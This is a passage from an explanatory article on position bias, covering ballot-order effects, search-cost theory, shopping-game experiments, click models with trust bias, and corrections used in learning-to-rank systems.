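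In general elections, Ho and Imai found no detectable effect of being listed first on the ballot for major-party candidates, but minor-party candidates gained. In primaries, where voters choose a party's candidate, everyone gained from being first. Major-party candidates typically got about two percentage points more of their party's vote, and minor-party candidates could increase their vote by half. Being first added two to three points in nonpartisan races, which have no party labels on the ballot. Ho and Imai calculate that ballot order might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of the primaries.

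Party labels probably explain much of this pattern. In a general election, a voter who wants a Democrat can find one anywhere on the ballot. In a Democratic primary, all the candidates share that label, so a voter who knows nothing else about them may settle for an early name. Similarly, Guan and Cutrell found that rank mattered less in web search when people could easily recognise the website they wanted.

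Some earlier estimates were much larger. Krosnick, Miller and Tichy (2003) reported that George W. Bush gained 9.5 percentage points in California in 2000 from being listed first instead of last. Ho and Imai argue that such results come partly from testing many candidates separately, since a few will show large effects by chance. California also holds only one lottery per election, so a candidate may happen to be listed first in districts where they are already popular. Pooling 80 races reduces both problems, which makes the small estimates more believable.

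Trust in a ranker probably does not explain the ballot results, although voters could have had some reason to read meaning into the order. Until 1975, California listed incumbents first in most statewide races, and some older voters may have continued to expect this. But that expectation would not easily explain why being listed first helped candidates in primaries and made no detectable difference to major-party candidates in general elections.

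### How the effects compare

| Setting | How the order varied | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expedia hotels | Random | Clicks | Middle to top: +1.8 points (about 40% of the average) |
| Expedia hotels | Random | Bookings | Middle to top: +0.10 points (about 38% of the average) |
| Expedia hotels | Random | Bookings after a click | None detected |
| NBER papers | Order in which staff finished checks | Views | First place: +33% |
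| NBER papers | Order in which staff finished checks | Downloads | First place: +30% |
| NBER papers | Order in which staff finished checks | Citations | First place: +27% |
| arXiv papers | Reached first place by accident | Early downloads | First place: +44% to +53% |
| arXiv papers | Reached first place by accident | Citations | First place: +38% to +71% |
| California general elections, major parties | Lottery, then rotation | Votes | None detected |
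| California primaries, major parties | Lottery, then rotation | Votes | First place: about +2 points |
| California nonpartisan races | Lottery, then rotation | Votes | First place: +2 to +3 points |

An average of these numbers would be meaningless because they are in different units and come from different comparisons. Two extra percentage points would give a candidate with 40% of the vote 5% more votes, but would give one with 4% of the vote 50% more. The hotel figures compare the top of the list with the middle, the NBER figures compare first place with every other paper that week, and the arXiv figures compare medians for the first paper with those for papers well below it.

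The choices also differ in how many options people can pick and how much they can find out about them. A voter can pick only one candidate for each office, so any vote a candidate gains from being listed first is lost by another, whereas a physicist can download as many papers as they like. A hotel customer can check the price, reviews and photographs before paying, while a voter in a primary for state controller may have only a list of names and occupations.

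## Why do people favour the top of a list?

California's primaries, where a lottery sets the order of names, suggest that people can favour the top of a list even when nobody has ranked it, so trust in a ranker cannot fully explain position bias. Researchers have proposed at least four other explanations, several of which may operate at once, but each implies a different way to weaken the effect.

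| Explanation | What should weaken the pull of the top |
|---|---|
| Looking further takes time and effort | Making lower items easier to inspect, or making a better choice worth more |
| People stop at the first item that is good enough | Putting visibly poor items at the top |
| People read from the top, and the screen shows the top first | Changing the layout |
| The first item sets the standard for judging the rest | Having people judge each item separately |
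| People infer that whoever ordered the list put better items first | Telling people that the order is random |

### The cost of looking further

Suppose a reader has found a result worth 6 on some scale of usefulness and could open one more. The next result is worth 10 with probability 0.2 and is otherwise useless. Opening it would therefore gain the reader 4 with probability 0.2, an expected gain of 0.8. If the time and effort of opening it are equivalent to losing 1 on the same scale, the reader should stop. If the probability were 0.3, the expected gain would be 1.2 and the reader should open it.

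Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out how to make such choices among many options. He imagined a row of closed boxes, each with an uncertain reward and a cost of opening it. The searcher can open as many as they like but keeps only the best reward. Each box has a reservation price, which is the reward in hand that would make the searcher indifferent between opening that box and stopping. Leaving aside any delay, the reservation price z of a box with cost c and uncertain reward x satisfies

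c = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where the right-hand side is the expected improvement on z. The best strategy is to open the box with the highest reservation price first, and to stop once the best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

For a box that contains a reward R with probability p and is otherwise empty, the formula becomes z = R − c/p. The unopened result in the example has a reservation price of 10 − 1/0.2 = 5, which is less than the 6 the reader already has, so the reader stops. If the probability were 0.3, the reservation price would be about 6.7 and the reader would open the result.

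In this theory, position bias arises when lower items take more effort to reach, since more effort means a lower reservation price. Even without this extra effort, a careful searcher would not always start with the item that is best on average. In Weitzman's example, one research project would save a company either 100 or 55, with equal probability, and another would save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The first project is worth nearly three times as much on its own, but the company should still start with the second, because a saving of 240 would end the search.

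In *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024) built a shopping game based on the theory. Players saw a vertical list of products, each with a visible bonus of about 20 points. Clicking a product cost one point and revealed a second bonus, which averaged 40 points but varied much more. Players then chose one product and earned both of its bonuses, which the researchers converted into money.

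People inspect fewer products when clicking has a cost. When each click cost a point, players opened about two products per round, even from a list of twenty, and opened every product in 0.1% of rounds. Fong, Natan and Pantle's *Online Appendix to Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* describes a small pilot with free clicks, in which players opened between 4.5 and 7.4 products on average, depending on the version of the game, and opened every product in 12% of rounds.

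It is less clear that effort explains why people start at the top. If they started there because lower products took a little more effort to reach, position should matter less when searching is more rewarding. In another follow-up, Fong and colleagues made searching about four times as rewarding. Players opened more products, but the effect of position did not change.

### Stopping at the first good-enough item

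Satisficing can look identical to Weitzman's careful calculation. If all the unopened boxes have the same prospects and the same cost, they share one reservation price, and the best strategy is to stop at the first reward above it. To tell a satisficer from a calculating searcher, researchers have to change the costs or prospects and see whether the person's standard changes too. The pilot with free clicks suggests that people's standards do change.

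Both accounts predict that people will look further when the top items are poor, and they do. Guan and Cutrell found that people looked at an average of 3.5 results when the best one was at the top and 6.1 when it was at rank 8.

It is harder to show that people settle for a worse result than they could have found. *Cognitive Biases in Search* (Azzopardi, 2021), a review of more than thirty experiments, makes this point about the Dublin students who answered computer science questions. They needed only a page with the right answer, so a student who stopped at the first such page lost nothing by not reading on.

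People also sometimes go back up a list instead of only working down it until something satisfies them. In the first version of the shopping game, when players clicked on more than one product, 62% of the time they went back up to a product above one they had already opened. However, the visible bonuses gave them a reason to start in the middle, which a page of unread snippets would not.

### Reading order and layout

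People may favour the top because they start reading there. If so, some position bias should remain even when every item is visible and equally easy to click, and the order means nothing. One group in Fong and colleagues' first experiment came close to those conditions. The list's ten products fitted on a standard desktop screen, and the researchers told the players that the order was random. Players still clicked more often near the top. Moving a product down one place reduced its chance of a click by as much as taking 0.3 points off its visible bonus. Fong and colleagues call this a search cost, but their term includes the habit of reading from the top.

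Position can matter even with only two items. In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (2020), participants had to pick the better of two answers, one above the other, and position affected their choice. They had no financial reason to choose well, so some may have picked the first answer to finish quickly.

Reading order may also help explain why the last item sometimes does well. In *Being in the Right Place*, Novarese and Wilson (2013) randomised the order of papers in some of the emails that tell economists about new work. The top paper got extra downloads, but the bottom paper also got more than the one directly above it. As with the NBER and arXiv lists, neither a belief that the list runs from best to worst nor growing fatigue would predict that rise. The end of an email may just be an easy place to look, though Novarese and Wilson think limits on memory or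 reasoning could also be responsible.

When the order was random, the top place kept its advantage only in long lists. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found a similar pattern on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, where users' preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers.

Standard search theory does not predict that the effect of rank grows with the length of the list. If people discover items one at a time and stop when satisfied, the number of items they never reach should make no difference, according to *Optimal Search and Discovery* (2019). If they can see all the items from the start and choose which to inspect, a longer list should leave the effect of rank unchanged or make it smaller. But some of the growth may be arithmetic, because the gap between the top item and the average item will be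 larger in a longer list if few people reach the extra items.

### Anchoring on the first item

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information, even if it is wrong or irrelevant. On this account, people look at the first item more, and its content also changes how they judge everything after it.

The evidence that earlier results have more influence is mixed. Azzopardi's review covers two experiments on health searches in which the first result had the most influence on people's final answers, and one in which later results mattered more. It also describes experiments in which people paid to judge relevance rated later items higher if they had seen poor examples first than if they had seen better ones. This is a contrast effect, where a weak first item raises the ratings of the items below it. If it also applies to ordinary lists, the first item would benefit from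 its place only when it was good.

Azzopardi also warns that researchers often confuse anchoring with a general preference for early items. People may click a result because they saw it first, without it changing their opinion of the others. Anchoring therefore has the weakest support of the five explanations for why people click near the top, although it may affect their beliefs more than their clicks.

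### Inferring that the top items are better

People expect good results at the top. Guan and Cutrell asked participants how strongly they agreed that the information they wanted would be in the top five results, and the average answer was 5.8 on a seven-point scale. But this expectation may not affect what people click. A more direct test is to tell some people that the order means nothing and see whether they still favour the top.

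Fong and colleagues did this in their first experiment, in which 961 people played ten rounds. The table shows, in points of visible bonus, how much moving a product down one place reduced its chance of a click.

| Order of the products | What players knew about the order | Effect of moving down one place |
|---|---|---|
| Random | That it was random | Same as losing 0.3 points |
| Random | Nothing | Same as losing 0.3 points |
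| Roughly from largest to smallest hidden bonus | Nothing | Same as losing 0.55 points |

Telling players that the order was random made no detectable difference, even in the first round. So they did not seem to bring a belief from online shopping that the top products would be better. But players with the informative list learned to favour the top as they played, and earned more as a result.

By this measure, what players had learned accounts for a little under half of the position effect in the informative lists (0.25 of 0.55 points). A statistical model in the 2024 draft put the share higher, at 65% of the difference in clicks between the first and tenth products, but Fong and colleagues later dropped that model. The experiment is good evidence that inference and something else both matter, but it cannot establish exactly how much each contributes.

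Their second experiment, with 3,533 people, tested what happens when a ranking stops being informative without warning. Participants played fifteen rounds with twenty products each. One group saw informative lists for ten rounds and then random ones. In the eleventh round, this group clicked the first product as often as people whose lists were still informative, and 50% more often than people who had known from the start that the order was random. The group took several rounds to adjust.

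This weakens the usual interpretation of random lists on real websites. Expedia's customers presumably did not know when their hotels were in random order, so the cost that Ursu estimated for each place down the list may include an expectation that lower hotels would be worse, as well as the effort of scrolling. Ursu's test with unnamed hotels gave weak evidence against this. In the shopping game, once Fong and colleagues allowed for learning, the estimated cost of opening a product rose only from 6 cents at the top to 8 cents at rank 20.

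Researchers can't reliably measure position bias just by leaving a randomly ordered list in place. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022), a study of Thumbtack, a website for hiring local professionals, warns that customers may behave differently once they notice that a ranking is poor. An estimate made after that point would not apply to a ranking they trusted.

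The players may not have been making inferences at all. Those who found a large hidden bonus at one rank became more likely to click the same rank in the next round, but no more likely to click the ranks next to it. Someone who had worked out that the list ran from best to worst should have clicked the nearby ranks more too. When the researchers asked players to predict the bonuses at ranks 1, 10 and 20, the answers did not match how they had been clicking. Fong and colleagues suggest that the question was confusing or the reward for a correct answer too small. The players may also have picked up a habit that won them bonuses, without forming any view about who or what had ordered the list.

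Knowing what other people chose can also influence judgment. Azzopardi describes experiments in which relevance judges saw what percentage of earlier judges had considered a result relevant. They tended to agree with the figure even when the researchers had made it up, but genuine figures influenced them more and made their judgments more accurate. *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* also found that position had a larger effect when participants were under social influence. Seeing that others liked the top item therefore gives people a second, possibly good, reason to choose it.

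### Is it a mistake to follow the order?

Azzopardi defines a cognitive bias as a systematic departure from rational decision-making. Position bias need not be one, because rank can contain useful information.

Suppose a ranker puts the better of two results first 80% of the time. A reader who compares the snippets identifies the better result 70% of the time, and the reader's mistakes are independent of the ranker's. On one page, the reader thinks the second result is better. There are two ways this could happen:

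- The ranker is right and the reader is wrong, with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.
- The ranker is wrong and the reader is right, with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

The reader prefers the second snippet to the first 38% of the time. In those cases, the first result is still better with probability 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, so the reader should click it.

A researcher with an eye tracker would see trust bias in this reader, even though the first result was the best choice available. Trust bias in a click record therefore does not prove that anyone made a mistake.

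The reader in this example would do just as well without reading the snippets. Always following the ranker gives the right answer 80% of the time, and a second opinion that is always 70% reliable never justifies overruling it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, extended Weitzman's theory to searchers who can take a box without opening it. They save the effort of inspecting it but may find the contents worse than they expected, which is less likely when the ranker is better.

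Azzopardi writes that Pan and colleagues defended the Cornell students in a similar way. They argued that people learn from experience that the top result is usually relevant, and called the habit of choosing it a "fast and frugal heuristic", a simple rule that saves effort and usually works.

Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information*, asked how far down a list a sensible person should go if they have some information of their own. In their model, an employer sees an imperfect ranking of candidates and knows which ones already have jobs. Employed candidates are more likely to be good but less likely to accept an offer. If one candidate is far better than the rest, the employer should look a limited distance down the list for someone with the employment status it prefers, and take the top candidate if it finds no one. As the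 ranking becomes more accurate, that distance shrinks or stays the same. So someone who relies more on rank as a search engine improves may be acting sensibly.

The players who knew that the order was random did not have this reason to start at the top. Their best strategy was to start with the product that had the largest visible bonus, unless lower products took more effort to inspect. In the second experiment, they did so only 31% of the time. Those who started with the first product gave up 1.7 more points of visible bonus than those who started with the tenth. But 500 points were worth a dollar, so the difference was about a third of a cent, and comparing twenty numbers may not have been worth the effort.

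### When following the order goes wrong

The 70% in the example is an average, and people are more reliable on some pages than others. Suppose that on half of all pages the difference between the snippets is clear, and the reader picks the better result 90% of the time. On the other half the reader can only guess, and is right 50% of the time. If the ranker is 80% reliable on both kinds of page, a reader who always follows it will be right 80% of the time. A reader who follows it only on the unclear pages, and trusts their own judgment on the clear ones, does better and will be right 85% of the time.

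People seem to avoid the most obvious mistakes of this kind, as Abualsaud and Smucker's participants did when only one result was plausible. Guan and Cutrell's participants often passed over the best result when it was in second place, but they may not have had such clear evidence. If they didn't, following the search engine's ranking could have been reasonable.

The 80% may also be too high. Schultheiß and colleagues cite a comparison in which the top results were only slightly more relevant than results much further down. They also point out that website owners hire specialists to raise their pages in the rankings, so a high place may partly reflect money and skill. Search engines use clicks to adjust their rankings, but if people click on a result because it is first, their clicks add little independent evidence that it belongs there.

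A ranker may also be designed for other aims, such as selling the products with the highest profit margins. Suppose it puts the better of two items first only 40% of the time. A reader who still believes the figure is 80% will follow the ranking and be right 40% of the time, although their own judgment would have been right 70% of the time.

Fong and colleagues created a ranking like this in their second experiment. After five or ten rounds with informative lists, the software began putting the two products with the smallest hidden bonuses first and second. Players opened more products and slowly learned to avoid the top of the list. The researchers estimated that such a switch would reduce consumers' gains by 0.84%. A model that attributed the whole position effect to effort predicted a loss of 3.3%, because in that model people keep clicking the top products however bad they are.

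The smaller estimate depends on people noticing that the ranking has got worse. In the game, players saw the hidden bonus as soon as they clicked, and the researchers expect people to learn more slowly when quality is harder to judge. Someone who buys a mediocre product or reads a wrong answer may never find out that there was a better one further down, and would then have no reason to stop trusting the list.

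## How can click records separate not looking from trusting the ranking?

A search engine or online shop records which items it displayed, in what order, and which ones people clicked, but it usually cannot tell where people looked. A click is fairly good evidence of interest, but a missing click could mean that the person never saw the item or that they saw it and didn't want it. Researchers use click models to tell these cases apart. Each model is a set of assumptions about how looking and judging combine to produce a click, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on the accuracy of those assumptions.

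### Two early models

The simplest model still in wide use is the position-based model, which splits a click into two steps. A person looks at the item at rank k with probability θₖ. Someone who has looked finds the item relevant with probability R, and clicks if they do:

P(click) = θₖ × R

In this model, looking depends only on the rank, and relevance depends only on the item and the search. In the carpet example, we can set θ₁ to 1, which gives page A a relevance of 0.6 and page B 0.4. Both pages got half as many clicks in the lower place, so θ₂ is 0.5, and the model fits the table exactly.

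The formula has no term for trust, so θ includes any reason searchers click less on lower results. The estimate therefore does not mean that half the searchers never looked at the lower page.

The cascade model has no separate term for rank. People read down from the top, click the first result they find relevant, and stop. A result therefore gets a click only if it is relevant and everything above it has failed to satisfy the reader:

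P(click at rank k) = Rₖ × (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × … × (1 − Rₖ₋₁)

Suppose carpet pages A and B again have relevance 0.6 and 0.4. When A drops below B, its click rate falls from 60% to 36% (0.6 × 0.6). When B drops below A, its click rate falls from 40% to 16% (0.4 × 0.4). B loses a larger share of its clicks because the page above it is more relevant. In the position-based model both pages would lose the same share, so a swap experiment can distinguish the two models.

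In 2008, Craswell and Taylor reported a large test of this kind, in which they altered the order of results on a major search engine. They compared four explanations of position bias with a simple statistical baseline, and the cascade model best explained the clicks at early ranks. Two simpler explanations fitted poorly: that attention just fades down the page, and that some people click the top result whatever it is. The second describes the crudest form of trust, and its poor fit does not settle whether people read a snippet and then give it extra credit for its rank.

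The cascade model allows only one click per search and assumes that people keep reading until they click or reach the end of the list, but many of Abualsaud and Smucker's participants gave up sooner. Radlinski and Joachims also found a pattern that contradicts the model. On their search engine for academic papers, people were slightly more likely to click a result when the one above it was better. They thought that a very poor result made people stop reading. The cascade model probably suits searches for a single fact, where people can stop at the first good page, better than searches for papers, where they may want several.

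### Position bias differs between searches

Gollapudi and Panigrahy's *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) kept the position-based formula but let θ vary by query. Someone who searches for "cnn" wants one website and expects it at the top, while someone who searches for "voice recognition" may want to compare several.

They fitted their model to a month of clicks on a commercial search engine, covering 128,211 queries. Its predictions of held-back click rates had an average error of 29%, compared with 39% for the ordinary position-based model, which uses one set of θ values for all queries. A more elaborate model, in which the chance of looking also depends on how far down the last click was, had an error of 43%.

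The table shows the clicks a result would get at rank 6 as a percentage of those it would get at rank 1. The figures come from a curve fitted to each query's clicks, so they are approximate.

| Query | Clicks at rank 6 compared with rank 1 |
|---|---|
| yahoofinance | 0.01% |
| winzip | 1.5% |
| types of snakes | 13% |
| sports injuries | 43% |
| dental insurance | 79% |
| brain tumor symptoms | 93% |

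This is compatible with Guan and Cutrell's finding that clicks fell more slowly when people were looking for a particular website, because they moved the right website itself down the page. In ordinary search logs, the right website is nearly always at the top, so a result at rank 6 for "yahoofinance" is below the page that almost everyone wants. Its low figure may have little to do with people's general reluctance to look at rank 6, since most people have already clicked the result above, as in the cascade model.

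The exact percentages are also doubtful because nobody randomised the order of the results. The search engine may have moved a result up just when more people wanted it, which would exaggerate the benefit of a high rank. Gollapudi and Panigrahy also left out every combination of result and rank that got no clicks, which probably makes the low ranks look better than they were. Even so, the range is so wide that a single set of θ values for a whole search engine must be badly wrong for many queries.

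### Adding trust to the formula

None of these models has room for a person who looks at a result and thinks better of it because of its rank. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, turned the idea from the Cornell eye-tracking study into a formula. In their model, a person who looks at a relevant item at rank k clicks it with probability εₖ⁺, and a person who looks at an irrelevant one clicks it by mistake with probability εₖ⁻:

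P(click) = θₖ × [εₖ⁺ × R + εₖ⁻ × (1 − R)]

R is now the probability that the item is actually relevant, whether or not the person thinks so. If people never made mistakes, ε⁺ would be 1 and ε⁻ would be 0 at every rank, and the formula would reduce to the position-based model. Trust bias makes these probabilities differ between ranks. For example, people who look at an irrelevant item may click it more often at rank 1 than at rank 5.

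The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, fitted the model to two weeks of searches in Gmail and Google Drive from May 2018. These services show five or six results while a person types, and the list disappears after one click. The trust model predicted clicks in the second week 3% to 5% better than the position-based model did, on a standard measure of fit.

According to the estimates, people who looked at a relevant result were about equally likely to click it at any of the top five ranks. Irrelevant results got far more clicks per look at the top than lower down. So trust seemed to make people accept poor results near the top but rarely reject good ones lower down. The estimated share of people who looked at the lower results was also higher than in the position-based model, presumably because θ no longer had to account for the whole effect of rank.

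This is weaker evidence of trust than it may seem, because nobody judged which private emails and files were relevant. The model estimated relevance from what the search engine had recorded about each one. If those records missed something that both made an email useful and raised its rank, the model would have classed sensible clicks as mistakes.

### Correcting the clicks

A company that knows θ can correct its click records with inverse propensity scoring, which weights each click by 1/θ. If a quarter of people look at rank 8, each click there counts as four. When the position-based model is right, this recovers relevance on average, because dividing θ × R by θ leaves R.

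It no longer works when trust affects clicks. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* shows why by rearranging the trust formula into a straight line:

P(click) = αₖ × R + βₖ, where αₖ = θₖ(εₖ⁺ − εₖ⁻) and βₖ = θₖ × εₖ⁻

Here β is the click rate of a completely irrelevant item at that rank, and α is how much higher the rate is for a completely relevant one. The next table uses made-up values to compare item X at rank 1 with item Y at rank 5.

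| | X, at rank 1 | Y, at rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
| True relevance | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| θ | 1 | 0.4 |
| α | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| β | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Click rate | 53% | 20% |
| Click rate divided by θ | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Click rate minus β, divided by α | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Y is the better item, but X gets more than twice as many clicks. Dividing by θ closes most of the gap but still leaves X ahead. Subtracting β and then dividing by α recovers the true relevance of both.

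No other choice of weights would solve the problem. With these values, a completely irrelevant item gets 35% of possible clicks at rank 1 and 4% at rank 5, so a click at rank 5 would have to count almost nine times as much as one at rank 1. A completely relevant item gets 95% and 36%, so a click at rank 5 should count only 2.6 times as much. To choose the right weight, the company would already have to know how relevant the item was.

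Agarwal and colleagues had tried to solve this by weighting each click. They divided it by θ and multiplied it by ε⁺/(ε⁺ + ε⁻), a rough estimate of the chance that a clicked item is relevant. In the example, X would score 0.39 and Y 0.45, which is the right order. But if Y's relevance were 0.4 instead of 0.5, Y would score 0.38 and fall behind X again.

Unlike a weight, the subtraction also applies when nobody clicks. Each time the company shows an item at rank 1, it deducts 0.35 from the item's total, since even a useless item would gain that much there on average. In tests with simulated clicks, this correction came closer to the best possible ranking than earlier methods did. Real people may not behave like the simulated ones, and the method needs good estimates of α and β for every rank.

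Large weights also make the results unstable. If only one person in fifty looks at a rank, each click there counts as fifty, and a few accidental clicks can change the order. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (Oosterhuis, 2023) reduces this problem by predicting each item's relevance first and using the weighted clicks only to correct the prediction. In simulations with lists of five items, this method needed fewer than a million recorded interactions to match ordinary weighting with a billion.

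### How a ranking confirms itself

Companies do this because a ranking system that learns from raw clicks can preserve its own mistakes. In the example, X starts at the top and gets 53% against Y's 20%, so the system rates X higher and leaves it there. If Y had started at the top, it would have got 65% and X about 14%, and the system would have kept Y there instead.

Dividing by θ does not break the loop here, since X would still score 0.53 against 0.50. Items that start near the bottom suffer most. They get few clicks, and *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* warns that the system may then treat them as irrelevant.

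An early attempt to avoid this had the opposite fault. Researchers assumed that a person who clicked the fourth result after skipping the first three preferred it to all three. That is reasonable for a single search, but every preference collected this way favours a lower result over a higher one. Radlinski and Joachims pointed out that a system could satisfy all of these preferences by reversing the list. They proved that a system trained on data from their random swaps would eventually learn the best order, if there is one and their assumptions about clicks hold.

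### Where the estimates come from

The most direct way to estimate θ is to shuffle the results. If every item is equally likely to appear at every rank, average relevance is the same at each rank, so in the position-based model any difference in average click rates between ranks must come from θ. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* describes such a randomisation programme at Thumbtack.

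A full shuffle gives people worse lists, so some companies swap only neighbouring results and multiply the click ratios between ranks. If results get half as many clicks at rank 2 as at rank 1, and 80% as many at rank 3 as at rank 2, then θ₃ is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of θ₁. Companies can also search their old records for items that appeared at several ranks, perhaps because they were testing two ranking systems at once.

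The average click rates from a shuffle are not enough to fit the trust model, because they give one number for each rank and the model has three unknowns at each rank (θ, ε⁺ and ε⁻). Agarwal and colleagues instead used expectation-maximisation, which starts with a guess at all the values and works out what probably happened in each search. In the position-based model, for example, suppose the current guess is that θ is 0.4 and an item's relevance is 0.5. The chance of no click is then 80%, made up of a 60% chance that the person didn't look and a 20% chance that they looked and weren't interested. Each missing click therefore counts as three-quarters "not seen" and one-quarter "not wanted". The method uses these shares to calculate better values, and repeats both steps until the values settle.

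The estimated values can be wrong if the records contain too little variety. An item that always appears at rank 2 and gets clicks 20% of the time could have a relevance of 0.5 if 40% of people look at that rank, or 0.25 if 80% look. More searches with the same order won't help, because both explanations predict the same clicks. Statisticians say that such values are not identifiable.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out how much variation in items' ranks is enough to separate the effects of rank and relevance in a related type of model that is popular in industry. The model adds a score for rank to a score for relevance and converts the total into a click probability. It is enough for shared items to link the ranks in a chain, with one item appearing at both ranks 1 and 2, another at ranks 2 and 3, and so on. Gollapudi and Panigrahy found a similar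 condition for their own model in 2010.

If the order never changes, comparing similar items at different ranks can sometimes reveal the effect of rank. A hotel that always appears at rank 2 may closely resemble one that always appears at rank 5, so a difference in their clicks is some evidence of that effect. In simulations by Hager and colleagues, models that used items' features recovered the true effect of rank even when the order was completely fixed. The method becomes harder with more features, because fewer items are alike in all of them.

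Even when the values are identifiable, a click model that leaves out relevant information can estimate them wrongly. In another simulation, the ranking system used 136 features of each page, while the click model had only the first 100. The click model's estimates of position bias were wrong, and the errors grew as the order became less random. The ranking system had used the missing features to decide which pages to put at the top, so the click model counted part of the pages' quality as an effect of rank.

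A single estimate does not reveal these problems. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) therefore estimate a range of plausible values for each θ and each item's relevance. They acknowledge that their method can favour ranges that are too narrow, so the ranges are a rough guide to the uncertainty. Their model also has no term for trust.

### What clicks alone cannot settle

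Even perfect estimates of α and β would not fully separate looking from trusting. At rank 5 in the worked example, θ was 0.4, ε⁺ was 0.90 and ε⁻ was 0.10. The next table compares these values with two other sets.

| Share of people who look at rank 5 | Clicks per look, relevant item | Clicks per look, irrelevant item | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 10% | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 45% | 5% | 0.32 | 0.04 |
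| 100% | 36% | 4% | 0.32 | 0.04 |

In the top row, most people never look at rank 5, but those who do nearly always recognise a relevant item. In the bottom row, everyone looks, but most people pass over a relevant item. All three rows produce the same clicks for any item, so we can't tell them apart from click data, however much we collect. We can conclude only that at least 36% of people look, since this model allows at most one click per look.

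This matters a lot to a designer deciding whether to make the lower results easier to reach, but little to a company that only wants a better ranking, because the correction uses α and β and works equally well in all three cases. It also weakens the finding from Gmail and Google Drive that relevant results got nearly the same clicks per look at every rank. That estimate depends on how the fitting method divided the effect between θ and ε⁺, which the clicks could not determine.

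The finding about irrelevant results is more reliable because it is based on comparing clicks on irrelevant and relevant items at the same rank, so the share of people who look cancels out. You can check for such a pattern in a swap experiment. If the position-based model is right, A's click rate at the top times B's lower down should equal B's at the top times A's lower down. In the carpet example, both products are 0.12 (0.6 × 0.2 and 0.4 × 0.3). For X and Y in the worked example, they differ (0.106 and 0.088).

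Less examination alone can't explain unequal products, but the other cause need not be trust. The cascade model's figures for the carpet pages give products of 0.096 and 0.144, with the smaller product when the better item is on top, as happens with trust. Gmail's list disappears after one click, so a good result near the top can take clicks from those below, as in the cascade model. Some of what Agarwal and colleagues measured as trust may be this effect.

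Eye trackers can measure looking separately from clicking, but only for a few dozen people at a time. Some companies also record whether a result appeared on the screen, which identifies people who never scrolled that far but not those who scrolled past without reading.

### Do the corrections work on real data?

Agarwal and colleagues tested their trust correction on live Gmail searches in August 2018, with about 100 million searches for each version of the ranking system. The version trained with the correction increased the share of searches that led to a click by 0.33% (plus or minus 0.28%), compared with a version that used weights from random swaps. A version based on the position-based model and the same fitting method gained 0.26%, which could have been chance. The trust correction probably helped a little, but the results do not show that it was better than the simpler position-based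 model.

Most other tests have used real pages with simulated clicks. In 2022 the Chinese search engine Baidu collected records of more than 1.2 billion searches, which let outside researchers test the corrections on real behaviour. Experts had also rated nearly 400,000 results for relevance. The team that released the data tried four corrections and found that none did better overall than training on raw clicks.

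In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) suspected that something had gone wrong, because randomly ordered results scored higher than any of the original systems. They removed placeholder entries, about a fifth of the data, and repeated the work with more methods on a smaller part of the records. Four ways of estimating position bias gave similar answers, all showing a strong advantage for the top ranks. Correcting for this bias made the models better at predicting clicks.

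When the researchers compared the new rankings with the experts' ratings, they found that the corrections helped slightly at best and sometimes made the rankings worse. They also trained six large language models to rank results from scratch. The best one scored 8.48 without any correction, while versions of it with two different corrections scored 7.45 and 7.80. A standard formula that matches the words of a query to the words on a page did better than every system they had trained on clicks.

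One possible reason is that clicks and expert ratings measure different things. An expert judges a page against a typed query, while a searcher may have a more particular need, so a system that learns what searchers want could score badly against expert ratings. The test was also harder than the training, because the systems learned from results that had reached the first page, while the experts had rated results from among the top thousand, and only about 13% of the rated queries appeared in the training data. Hager and colleagues tested only corrections for the position-based model, so the Baidu results are not direct evidence about correcting for trust.

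A newer method, described in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias* (2025), measures the part of the ranking process that its first-stage model cannot explain and uses this leftover part to correct a model of clicks. It does not estimate how many people look at each rank. The paper reports that the method beat existing corrections on both benchmark data and real industrial data. Given the Baidu results, though, beating other corrections is an easy test, and the comparison with no correction at all is more important.

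Earlier methods also could not measure how much bias remained after a correction. In *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) estimate how much information about bias has leaked into the relevance scores, and penalise the system for it during training. Their method improved rankings on standard benchmarks, especially when position and trust bias were both strong. Such benchmarks usually rely on simulated clicks, for which the researchers set the amount of trust bias. To test whether the gains hold for real searchers, Hager and colleagues suggest collecting clicks for the same queries that experts have rated, which the Baidu data mostly lack.

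## Does a high rank make people believe what they read?

A click shows that someone opened a page, but not that they believed it. People may open the top result because it is the easiest to reach and still doubt its contents. To find out whether a high rank makes information more believable, researchers have to ask people what they think of each result or of the search topic.

### Does rank make a result seem more credible?

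Researchers test whether rank affects credibility by varying it separately from other signs that a source is reliable. Westerwick (2013), in *Effects of Sponsorship, Web Site Design, and Google Ranking on the Credibility*, considered rank alongside a website's sponsor and design. Haas and Unkel (2017), in *Ranking versus reputation*, gave 222 university students results pages about working conditions in South Asia. They varied each result's rank, the type of website (such as a research institute or a private blog) and whether the information came from a scientific study or a company spokesperson. The type of website and the source of the information strongly influenced how credible the students found a result.

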